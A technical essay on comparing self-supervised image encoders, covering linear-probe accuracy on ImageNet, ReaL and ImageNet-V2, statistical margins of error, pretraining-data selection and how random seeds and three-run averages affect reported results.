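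Results in *DINOv2* count against another possible explanation, that frozen features generally cope worse with harder images than features trained for the task. The paper scored linear probes on five other self-supervised encoders pretrained only on ImageNet-1k (MAE, EsViT, MSN, Mugs and a small DINO transformer). Their validation accuracies range from 76.6% to 82.1%, and their ImageNet-V2 accuracies range from 0.1 points below the supervised line to 0.5 above it. All five are transformers, so the shortfall that Ozbulak and colleagues found may be related to self-supervised ResNet-50s, or to testing details such as how the software resizes and crops images. Testing a supervised ResNet-50 with the same code would help to decide, but they did not include one.

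On ReaL, probes and end-to-end networks behave more alike. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that a linear probe on CPC v2, an early self-supervised encoder, scores 71.5% on the original labels and 78.7% on ReaL. VGG-16, trained end to end, scores 71.6% and 79.0%. The probe's ReaL score is 0.3 points lower than VGG-16's, a gap about the size of the sampling error.

Other comparisons slightly favour the end-to-end networks. VGG-16 with batch normalisation scores 73.3% on the original labels and 80.6% on ReaL. Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL have almost the same validation accuracy but score 79.7% to 80.1% on ReaL, so their probes' mistakes are a little less likely than VGG-16's to be alternative correct answers. Across the twelve encoders, each extra point of validation accuracy corresponds to about 0.89 points on ReaL, close to the 0.86 that the ReaL paper reports for the weaker half of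 its models.

### Large encoders in 2023

*DINOv2* reports all three scores because researchers had developed most self-supervised methods with ImageNet validation accuracy as a guide, so that score alone might make these methods look better than they are. It tested its own four encoders and twelve others with the same code. Across all 16, the rank correlation with validation accuracy is 0.98 for ReaL and 0.97 for ImageNet-V2. The table gives accuracies in percent for some encoders that score close together on the validation set.

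| Encoder | Validation set | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 78.4 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 77.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| iBOT ViT-L/16 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 72.4 |
| Mugs ViT-L/16 | 82.1 | 86.9 | 70.8 |

If exactly one of two probes is right on 10% of the images, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is 0.28 points on the validation set, 0.29 on ReaL's 46,837 images and 0.62 on ImageNet-V2. By this measure, DINOv2's largest encoder ties with EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained encoder, on the validation set. It leads by 0.3 points on ReaL, which is about the margin of error, and by one point on ImageNet-V2, which would exceed the margin even if exactly one probe were right on 25% of the images.

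iBOT and Mugs separate more clearly. Their validation accuracies differ by 0.2 points, but iBOT leads by 0.6 on ReaL and 1.6 on ImageNet-V2. Mugs learned from ImageNet-1k alone, while iBOT learned from ImageNet-22k, the full collection of 14 million images. The additional images may have helped iBOT with photographs unlike those in the smaller set, although the pretraining methods differ too.

### DINOv3 and its competitors

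Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *DINOv3* with larger encoders and larger input images. They chose each probe's settings on the validation set and then applied the best classifier to the other test sets.

| Encoder | Validation set | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core ViT-G/14 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-g/16 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 81.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 81.4 |
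| AM-RADIOv2.5 ViT-g/14 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 ViT-3B/14 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 79.5 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B/14 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 79.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 79.5 |
| Web-DINO ViT-7B/14 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 77.1 |
| Franca ViT-g/14 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 75.3 |

PE-core and SigLIP2, both trained on captioned images, lead DINOv3 by 0.9 and 0.7 points on the validation set, well beyond sampling error. On ReaL and ImageNet-V2, the three encoders are within 0.2 points of each other, which Siméoni and colleagues call virtually the same performance.

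The tie on ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the margin of error there is 0.62 points. But a lead should normally grow on harder images. Under the difficulty model from the section on ImageNet-V2, a small gap between encoders with about 88% validation accuracy should be about 1.4 times as large on ImageNet-V2, so PE-core's lead of 0.9 points should grow to about 1.2. The observed lead is 0.2 points, a full point lower, which is somewhat more than sampling error on the two sets would usually produce. SigLIP2's lead falls short by about 0.8 points, which is borderline.

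A tie on ReaL doesn't prove that two strong encoders are equally good. The four best encoders all score between 90.3% and 90.5% on ReaL, although their validation accuracies span 1.3 points. Labelling errors in ReaL may be keeping the ReaL scores close together. AM-RADIO, an encoder trained to imitate several others, nearly ties with DINOv3 on ReaL but trails it by 1.2 points on ImageNet-V2, far more than sampling error could explain.

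The same paper quotes an even clearer case from earlier work, involving three vision transformers that Google pretrained on billions of labelled images. Their probes score 89.0%, 89.3% and 89.5% on the validation set and 90.6%, 90.7% and 90.9% on ReaL. On ImageNet-V2 they score 81.3%, 82.5% and 83.2%, a spread of 1.9 points. These probes followed a slightly different protocol, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

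Further down the table, EVA-CLIP leads DINOv2 by 0.6 points on the validation set but trails it by 0.4 on ReaL, and both differences exceed the margin. Their 0.2-point gap on ImageNet-V2 is noise. Franca, an encoder trained on open datasets, is 1.1 points behind Web-DINO on the validation set and 1.8 behind on ImageNet-V2, but 0.6 ahead on ReaL. Its ReaL score is nearly a point higher than those of encoders with similar validation accuracy in the 2023 comparison. No other encoder shows this pattern, so someone should repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions from it.

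*CanViT* notes that the original DINOv3 release gave only ReaL accuracy for the smaller encoders, so comparing them on validation, ReaL and V2 requires results from other groups. *CanViT*'s own probes on five of these encoders match or exceed the published ReaL scores.

### Base-size encoders in 2026

*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, from May 2026, reports validation, ReaL and V2 accuracy to two decimals for encoders of about 86 million parameters. The researchers trained each probe with a single learning rate for 12,500 steps of 128 images, about one and a quarter passes through the training set. They kept the one of ten checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy and tested that same classifier on ReaL and ImageNet-V2.

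| Encoder | Validation set | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 83.56 | 88.65 | 74.92 |
| DINOv2-Reg-B/14 | 83.44 | 88.18 | 74.75 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 82.45 | 86.84 | 72.98 |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 81.95 | 87.69 | 73.04 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5-B/16 | 80.53 | 85.78 | 70.60 |
| VECA-B/16 with 8 cores | 80.45 | 86.45 | 69.18 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 79.33 | 84.93 | 69.31 |

DINOv3's lead over DINOv2-Reg is within sampling error on the validation set but grows to 0.47 points on ReaL. That lead exceeds sampling error however much the two probes' mistakes overlap. The margin of error is largest if no image is missed by both probes. They would then differ in correctness on 23.2% of the set, and the margin would be 0.44 points. ImageNet-V2, where the gap is 0.17 points, is too small to confirm or refute the lead on ReaL.

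DINOv2-B leads SigLIP2-B by 0.50 points on the validation set, ties with it on ImageNet-V2 and trails it by 0.85 on ReaL. DINOv3 and SigLIP2 showed a similar reversal on ReImageNet, where the two had different kinds of classifier. Both encoders here have linear probes, so SigLIP2 can gain more from new labels even when the classifiers are of the same kind. But DINOv3-B stays ahead of SigLIP2-B in all three columns, by 1.61, 0.96 and 1.88 points. This suggests that the difference in classifiers contributed substantially to the ReImageNet result, although the encoders there were larger and the labels different.

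VECA, the paper's own network, was trained to imitate DINOv3 and lets image patches exchange information only through a few extra vectors, called cores. With eight cores, it scores within 0.08 points of AM-RADIO on the validation set, a difference of 40 images. It leads AM-RADIO by 0.67 points on ReaL but trails it by 1.42 on ImageNet-V2. Both gaps are too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. The reason is unclear, but ReaL uses the validation photographs with better labels, while ImageNet-V2 uses new photographs.

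### Pretraining images chosen for their likeness to ImageNet

The twelve ResNet-50 encoders were all trained on ImageNet's training images, so none had an advantage from its choice of data. Large encoders are trained on different datasets, and some of their creators selected images that resemble ImageNet's.

DINOv2's pretraining set has 142 million images. According to *DINOv2*, 14 million of them are ImageNet-22k. Another 57 million are web images that an earlier encoder placed close to ImageNet-22k images, and 41 million are web images it placed close to ImageNet-1k's training images. These three groups make up 79% of the set. Before selecting the web images, the researchers removed near-duplicates of the test images, so the web images should not include copies of those photographs, though the pretraining set does contain many similar ones.

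In the same paper, a large encoder trained on 142 million random web images reached a probe accuracy of 83.3% on the validation set, compared with 85.8% when trained on the selected images. On Places205, a collection of scenes that played no part in the selection, the gain was only 0.4 points. Training on ImageNet-22k instead gave a validation accuracy of 85.9%, and removing the 1,000 test classes from it lowered this to 85.3%. Most of the gain over random images therefore does not require images from the test classes.

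DINOv3 also learned partly from selected images. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images and combined 1.7 billion images chosen to cover visual concepts evenly, images retrieved for their likeness to selected datasets, and public datasets including ImageNet-1k. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet-1k images. Over the million steps of the main training phase, at 4,096 images per batch, those batches amount to about 320 passes through ImageNet's training set, without its labels.

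They compared these choices in shorter runs. The last column is for ObjectNet, a test set of deliberately difficult photographs of objects. Accuracies are in percent.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet validation set | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Chosen for even coverage | 85.4 | 72.3 |
| Chosen for likeness to other datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 |

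Choosing pretraining images by similarity added 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, while choosing them for even coverage gave nearly the reverse pattern of gains. The choice of pretraining images can therefore raise ImageNet accuracy without raising accuracy as much on other photographs of objects.

ReaL can't reveal such an advantage because it uses the same photographs as the validation set, and ImageNet-V2 can't reliably reveal one because it repeats ImageNet's collection method. *DINOv2* attributes its model's lead over EVA-CLIP on ImageNet-V2 to better generalization, but the lead could partly come from the millions of ImageNet-like web images in DINOv2's training data. Web-DINO scales up the DINOv2 method without selecting images. It trails DINOv2 by 1.4 points on the validation set and 2.4 on ImageNet-V2 but leads it by 3.3 on ObjectNet, although it is also about six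 times as large. Caption-trained encoders can have the same problem. Siméoni and colleagues mention one project that used supervised datasets to select its captioned images.

### What each column adds when comparing two encoders

Small differences in accuracy are easiest to detect on the validation set, because it has the most images of the three. But part of a probe's lead on that set may come from choosing its settings on the same images, or from guessing which of several valid labels ImageNet uses.

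ReaL tests for the second of these problems. A lead that disappears on ReaL, like DINO's over MoCo, probably depended on the original labels. A lead that remains isn't independently confirmed, because both scores use the same photographs, and an encoder that was lucky with them on one score was probably lucky on the other. ReaL is most useful for comparing encoders in the middle of the accuracy range and pairs trained in different ways, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. It hardly separates encoders that score near 90%.

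Only ImageNet-V2 uses photographs that played no part in choosing the probe's settings, so it is the best check on that kind of tuning. Under the difficulty model, gaps between encoders are about 1.2 to 1.4 times as large on ImageNet-V2 as on the validation set, but the margin of error is 2.2 times as large because there are fewer images. A true lead of half a point on the validation set therefore has only about an even chance of showing up on ImageNet-V2 as a gap beyond sampling error. Finding no gap there is weak evidence against a lead smaller than half a point, but a gap of more than a point between encoders that tie on the validation set is worth taking seriously.

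Two encoders can be compared on these scores only if both were probed with the same recipe, because changing the recipe moves all three scores together. DINOv2-B scores 84.5% on the validation set, 88.3% on ReaL and 75.1% on ImageNet-V2 in its original paper, but 82.45%, 86.84% and 72.98% in the 2026 comparison. These gaps of 1.5 to 2.1 points could be mistaken for a difference between two encoders.

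## Random seeds and averages over three runs

Training the same network twice on the same images rarely gives exactly the same accuracy. The training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights and to shuffle and crop the images. It generates these numbers from a starting value called the random seed, so a new seed produces a slightly different network. Many papers therefore repeat the training with three seeds and report the average accuracy. What readers can conclude from that average depends on which part of the training the seeds changed and how well three results can measure the variation between runs.

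### Encoder seeds and probe seeds

A linear-probe score comes from two training runs. The encoder seed controls pretraining, which is often very expensive, and the probe seed controls the short run that trains the linear classifier on the frozen features. Suppose a group pretrains E encoders with the same method and trains P probes on each. Let s_enc be the standard deviation of accuracy between encoders and s_probe the standard deviation between probes on the same encoder. The average of all the scores then has the variance

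s_enc²/E + s_probe²/(EP).

More probes per encoder reduce the second term but not the first. The table shows the standard error of the average (the square root of this variance), assuming standard deviations of 0.3 points between encoders and 0.05 points between probes.

| Encoders | Probes per encoder | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 |
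| 3 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Averaging over three encoders with one probe each reduces the standard error to 0.18 points, while averaging over three probes on one encoder hardly reduces it. A group with a single encoder can't detect this problem from its own data, because its three probes would differ by only about 0.05 points. The group would calculate a standard error of 0.03 points, a tenth of the true value.

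That small error bar is correct for someone deciding whether to download a particular encoder, because they only need to know how good that encoder is. But a claim that one pretraining method is better than another is about all the encoders each method could produce, so testing it requires several pretraining runs of each method.

The seed used to train a probe usually has little effect on accuracy, because training a linear classifier is a convex problem and runs that get close to the minimum make nearly the same predictions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy can vary more if training stops well short of the minimum.

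Changing either kind of seed leaves the test images the same, so averaging more runs does not reduce the sampling error that comes from the choice of images.

### Scanning thousands of seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much accuracy depends on the seed alone, limited to 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, each run of a small network took 30 seconds, so he could try 10,000 seeds. Training networks from scratch on ImageNet would have taken too long, so he started from three pretrained networks and ran 50 seeds on each.

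| Network and data | Seeds | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| Same, trained for longer | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, ImageNet | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| DINO ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| DINO vision transformer, ImageNet | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

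In the ImageNet runs, Picard trained a new linear classifier for one epoch and then fine-tuned the whole network, so these were not linear probes. All 50 runs shared the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the classifier's starting weights and the later training. He argues that the results therefore understate the variation one would see if pretraining were repeated too.

He worried about the gap of nearly half a point between the best and worst ImageNet runs, because researchers often treat half a point as a real improvement. But the gap between extremes grows with the number of runs. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 runs should lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 0.45 points if the standard deviation is 0.1. For 10,000 runs on CIFAR-10, the expected gap is 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points. The observed gap was 1.82 points,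 so the best and worst seeds were no more extreme than ordinary scatter would produce. Two single ImageNet runs would differ by less than 0.28 points in 95% of cases, so seeds alone would seldom explain a half-point difference unless someone had chosen the runs by their results.

### Why lucky seeds do not stay lucky

A seed may score well because it produced a better network or because the network happens to suit the test images. Jordan separated these explanations by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and checking whether those that did well on one half of the 10,000 test images also did well on the other. The networks' average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points.

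The quarter of the networks that scored best on the first half of the test set were only 0.02 points above average on the second half. Given the spread of the scores, their lead on the first half must have been about 0.25 points. The single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

The explanation is that many test images are borderline cases, which some runs get right and others wrong. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If an error on one image tells us nothing about errors on the others, the accuracy on n images varies between runs with the variance

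(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i),

as it would if each run tossed a separate biased coin for every image. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. Jordan proved that the small excess of the observed variance over the predicted one, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy varies on an unlimited supply of similar images. That genuine deviation was only 0.033 points. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034 points.

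The same reasoning shows why seed deviations on ImageNet are so often near 0.1. If two runs of one method differ in correctness on a share d of the images, and their errors are independent in this sense, the standard deviation of a single run is

√( d / (2n) ).

For a disagreement of d = 10% on the 50,000 validation images, the deviation is exactly 0.1 points. A deviation of that size can therefore occur even when the networks are equally good. On ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images, the same disagreement produces a deviation of 0.22 points.

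For a comparison between two single models, the paired margin of error from the first section, based on √(d/n), already covers most of this scatter, because the borderline images are among those that exactly one of the models gets right. Adding the full seed deviation would count the same noise twice, so only the genuine deviation has to be added. With d = 10% and a genuine deviation of 0.034 points for each method, the margin rises from 0.28 to 0.29 points.

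Retraining a stable network many times and keeping the best run therefore wastes computation, because the chosen network will have a higher test score but be no better on new photographs.

Both conclusions depend on training being stable and the test images resembling the training images. Jordan found a genuine deviation of 0.52 points for networks trained for only 4 epochs. For the ImageNet networks, the deviation was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on black-and-white sketches. Among 50 otherwise identical runs, one should expect to find two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. All these networks were trained end to end with labels, so the figures may not apply to self-supervised encoders.

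### Encoder seeds in a 2026 study

Few groups pretrain the same self-supervised encoder several times on ImageNet. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, a study of vision transformers in which one token attracts most of the network's attention. They pretrained six variants of a large vision transformer with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method from 2025, using three encoder seeds for each variant. Some variants have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Others have gates that can turn down the output of the attention layers, either for each number separately (elementwise) or for a whole attention head at once (headwise). The table gives their linear-probe accuracies in percent, with the mean and standard deviation calculated from them.

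| Variant | Seed 9000 | Seed 9001 | Seed 9002 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.31 | 69.37 | 69.44 | 69.37 | 0.07 |
| Registers | 69.14 | 69.37 | 69.42 | 69.31 | 0.15 |
| Elementwise gating | 69.56 | 69.49 | 69.52 | 69.52 | 0.04 |
| Elementwise gating and registers | 69.28 | 69.46 | 69.35 | 69.36 | 0.09 |
| Headwise gating | 69.02 | 69.05 | 69.13 | 69.07 | 0.06 |
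| Headwise gating and registers | 69.28 | 69.15 | 68.95 | 69.13 | 0.17 |

Pooling the variances of the six variants gives a standard deviation of 0.11 points, including any variation from the probes. This is well below the 0.3 points in the earlier illustration. It is about what borderline images alone would produce if two runs differed in correctness on 11% of the test set. Encoder seeds seem to have little effect on ImageNet accuracy here, though these results cover only one method on one architecture.

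The same encoders varied much more when Fesser and colleagues trained linear probes to label every patch of an image. They scored the probes by how much the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. On Pascal VOC, the three baseline encoders averaged 43.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. In a separate experiment with one baseline encoder and three probe seeds, the standard deviation on the same dataset was 0.05 points. The ratio of about 30 between these deviations is only a rough guide, because the experiments differed in how long the encoder and probe were trained and in whether the probe was trained on augmented images. Still, an error bar based on probe seeds would apparently have missed nearly all the variation between encoders.

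Networks trained on labels can also have similar accuracy but differ widely in other ways. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each test image, the researchers used a program to prove, where they could, that no change of the pixels below a certain size would alter the network's answer. At one such size, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Part of the contrast is artificial, because they stopped each training run as soon as its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. But the networks did differ in robustness, since their results on two separate halves of the test images correlated at more than 0.96.

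### What three runs can establish

With n runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true average is

mean ± t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for s being only an estimate. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 2.48 standard deviations. The factor in front of s falls quickly as runs are added.

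| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in observed standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |

If the true standard deviation were known, three runs would give a half-width of only 1.13 deviations. The half-width is larger because the deviation has to be estimated from the same three runs. In 95% of cases, a standard deviation calculated from three runs is between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true one. The largest deviation among the six LeJEPA variants is almost five times the smallest, but chance could easily produce that spread even if all six were equally variable.

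Papers often print "mean ± standard deviation", which readers may mistake for a 95% interval. With three runs, the range within one standard deviation of the mean contains the true average only 77% of the time. If the number after the ± is the standard error, that falls to 58%.

Such an interval can easily be too wide to detect a small difference. Suppose a new method beats an old one by an average of 0.10 points over three matched pairs of runs, and the three differences have a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The interval for the true difference runs from −0.62 to 0.82 points, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about which method is better.

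With three runs per variant, it is unclear from the LeJEPA results whether elementwise gating beats the baseline. Elementwise gating leads by 0.15 points on average, and all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs. The margin of error is 0.12 points when estimated from these two variants alone, but both happen to have small deviations. Pooling the deviation over all six variants raises the margin to 0.19 points, which is larger than the lead. The pooled estimate is more trustworthy because it draws on 18 runs, as long as the variants are about equally variable. Elementwise gating's lead of 0.46 points over headwise gating is well beyond either margin.

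### How many runs a small difference needs

The interval describes an experiment that has already taken place. When planning one, researchers usually want a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, the number of runs per method is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² = 15.7 × s²/δ².

If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes about 63. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 140. These estimates treat the standard deviation as known, so they are slightly too low when the estimate is only a handful of runs.

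With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points is about one in six. The chance reaches 80% only when the true difference is about 0.3 points. A three-run comparison that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Each 100-epoch LeJEPA run took about 300 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Training 16 encoders for each of two methods would take about 9,600 hours, compared with about 5,400 for the entire set of 18 encoders. This would only establish which method has the higher average on these 50,000 images, not whether its lead would hold on other photographs.

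### Reporting the best run

The best of several runs tends to overestimate what the method usually achieves. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 3 runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.5 above, and the best of 50 is about 2.2 above. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of 50 runs would therefore be expected to score 0.22 points above the mean by chance. Picard's best ImageNet runs were 0.20 to 0.26 points above their means.

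Such a gain matters most when researchers treat the two sides of a comparison unequally. If a group runs its own method 50 times and reports the best score, but runs the baseline once, its method will appear about 0.2 points better even if the two are identical. Picard points out that this selection can happen unintentionally, because researchers who keep adjusting a model and rerunning it are also scanning seeds, even if none of the adjustments has any effect. He suspects that peer review does the same on a larger scale, because the major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and favour those with high scores. Selecting lucky seeds adds to the inflation from choosing a probe's settings on the validation set.

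Papers should report the average with the spread and the number of runs. Picard recommends publishing the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. When there are only a few scores, as in the LeJEPA table, listing each one is better still, because readers can calculate any interval from them.

### What papers in 2026 report

Recent papers use the words "three seeds" for quite different experiments. The table sets out what the seeds varied in three of them.

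| Study and task | Encoders per method | Probes per encoder | What the published spread covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belekar and colleagues, ImageNet | 1 | 3 | No spread given |
| Fesser and colleagues, main comparison, ImageNet | 1 | 1 | No spread given |
| Fesser and colleagues, main comparison, labelling patches | 1 | 3 | Probe seeds |
| Fesser and colleagues, six variants, ImageNet | 3 | 1 | Individual scores for encoder seeds |
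| Fesser and colleagues, six variants, labelling patches | 3 | 1 | Encoder seeds |
| Erol and colleagues, small images | 4 | 5 | Encoder seeds, as a 95% interval |

*U-JEPA* (Belekar, Minz and Mital, 2026) presents a way to train image and text encoders together without contrasting matching and non-matching pairs. Its ImageNet score of 70.2% is an average over three probe seeds on one frozen encoder, reported without a standard deviation. OpenCLIP, trained on the same captioned images, scores 67.3%. The missing standard deviation matters little here, because even if encoder scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two single encoders would differ by more than 0.83 points only 5% of the time, and U-JEPA leads by 2.9. A more serious concern is that Belekar and colleagues trained the probes on the average patch token for U-JEPA but on the encoder's own image vector for OpenCLIP.

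In their main comparison, Fesser and colleagues pretrained one encoder for each of four variants, for 50 epochs. The patch-labelling results have error bars from three probe seeds, but the ImageNet results have none because, as the paper states, only one probe was trained alongside each encoder. Gating scores 0.8 points above the baseline on ImageNet in this comparison, but only 0.15 points above it in the three-seed experiment with 100 epochs. The shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen to its final value, so the deviation of 0.11 points measured in the longer runs may understate how much the shorter ones vary. One variant is surely worse than the baseline, since it scores 5.3 points lower. Testing whether the smaller gaps are real would require more encoders per variant.

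*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative design. The paper modifies InfoNCE, a common loss function that trains an encoder to pick out the altered copy of an image from among many other images. For most comparisons, the researchers pretrained four encoders per method and trained five probes on each. They averaged each encoder's five probe scores and calculated a 95% interval from the four averages. Treating the 20 scores as independent would have made the interval too narrow, by a factor of nearly four if probes on the same encoder barely differed.

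These intervals show which gains are convincing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the new loss raises a ResNet-18's accuracy from 50.01 ± 0.19% to 53.28 ± 0.28%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 81.55 ± 0.40% to 81.89 ± 0.30%. That difference of 0.34 points has a margin of error of about 0.4, so four encoders per method were not quite enough to establish a gain. The published intervals imply a standard deviation between encoders of about 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the dataset and network. The results for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, have no intervals. The new loss raises accuracy there by 3.4 points with a vision transformer and lowers it by 0.1 with a ResNet-18, and only the first difference is large enough to mean much without an interval.

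Papers in other fields also report improvements without a confidence interval. Le and Cao list 11 such papers, published between 2019 and 2026, that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness.

### When pretraining cannot be repeated

Many researchers don't have the computing resources to repeat large pretraining runs, so a rule that required three encoders for every claim would exclude most of the models people use. Picard estimated in 2021 that training his ImageNet networks from scratch would have taken 50 to 100 times his computing budget, and those networks were small by today's standards.

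With one encoder per method, a group can still make a sound claim about the encoders themselves. A paired comparison on the test images and a few probe seeds are enough to support the claim that one encoder, probed with a given recipe, classifies ImageNet photographs better than another.

A claim about the methods needs a larger lead. If the standard deviation between encoders is 0.1 points, two single encoders should differ by more than 0.28 points before anyone attributes the difference to the method. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, they should differ by more than 0.83. It is hard to know which deviation applies. One can measure it on smaller encoders or shorter runs and assume that it carries over, but that assumption can be badly wrong. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each on a sentence-pair task. The genuine deviation was 0.21 points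 for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, because training the larger model was unstable.

Results at several sizes can partly substitute for repeated runs. U-JEPA beats a CLIP encoder trained by the same researchers by 3.4 points with a small vision transformer and 6.0 with a base-size one, both pretrained on 3 million captioned images, and by 7.9 points with 12 million. Each comparison used newly trained encoders, so seed variation could explain the pattern only if it had helped U-JEPA all three times. This reasoning works for consistent leads of several points but is much weaker for differences of a tenth of a point that change sign from one size to the next.

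### Seeds are a narrow sample of possible models

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed, even with many runs. The seed is one of many settings, along with the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and the length of training. Runs that differ only in their seeds are "a small biased slice of the family" if the aim is to compare all the models two architectures can produce, and most of them are irrelevant if the aim is to compare the best model from each. In a sample of 85 papers on language processing, Bethard classed 48 as making risky use of seeds. Half of these fixed a single seed, and the other half compared methods using runs that varied only in the seed.

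To compare the best models, he recommends tuning the seed like any other setting and then using resampled test sets to judge the difference. To compare families of models, he recommends training many versions while varying all the settings.

Bethard's advice to tune the seed was meant for BERT-type language models, and for the large BERT a good seed does produce a better model. But for stable training on images, Jordan's results show that most of the gain would disappear on new test images. Varying all the settings requires someone to decide which values to include, and a method can look bad because the range contains learning rates that nobody would use.

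Still, the objection to seed-only intervals is sound for linear probes, because other choices change the score much more. LeJEPA's deviation across seeds was about 0.1 points, whereas DINOv2-B's score differs by two points between two published probing recipes, and batch normalisation of the features raised SimSiam's score by 31 points. An interval over encoder seeds keeps these choices fixed, so it shows how repeatable the result is under one recipe. To test whether one method's lead over another holds when the recipe changes, a group with a limited budget could change both the seed and the probe's learning rate in each new run, using the same set of reasonable learning rates for both methods.
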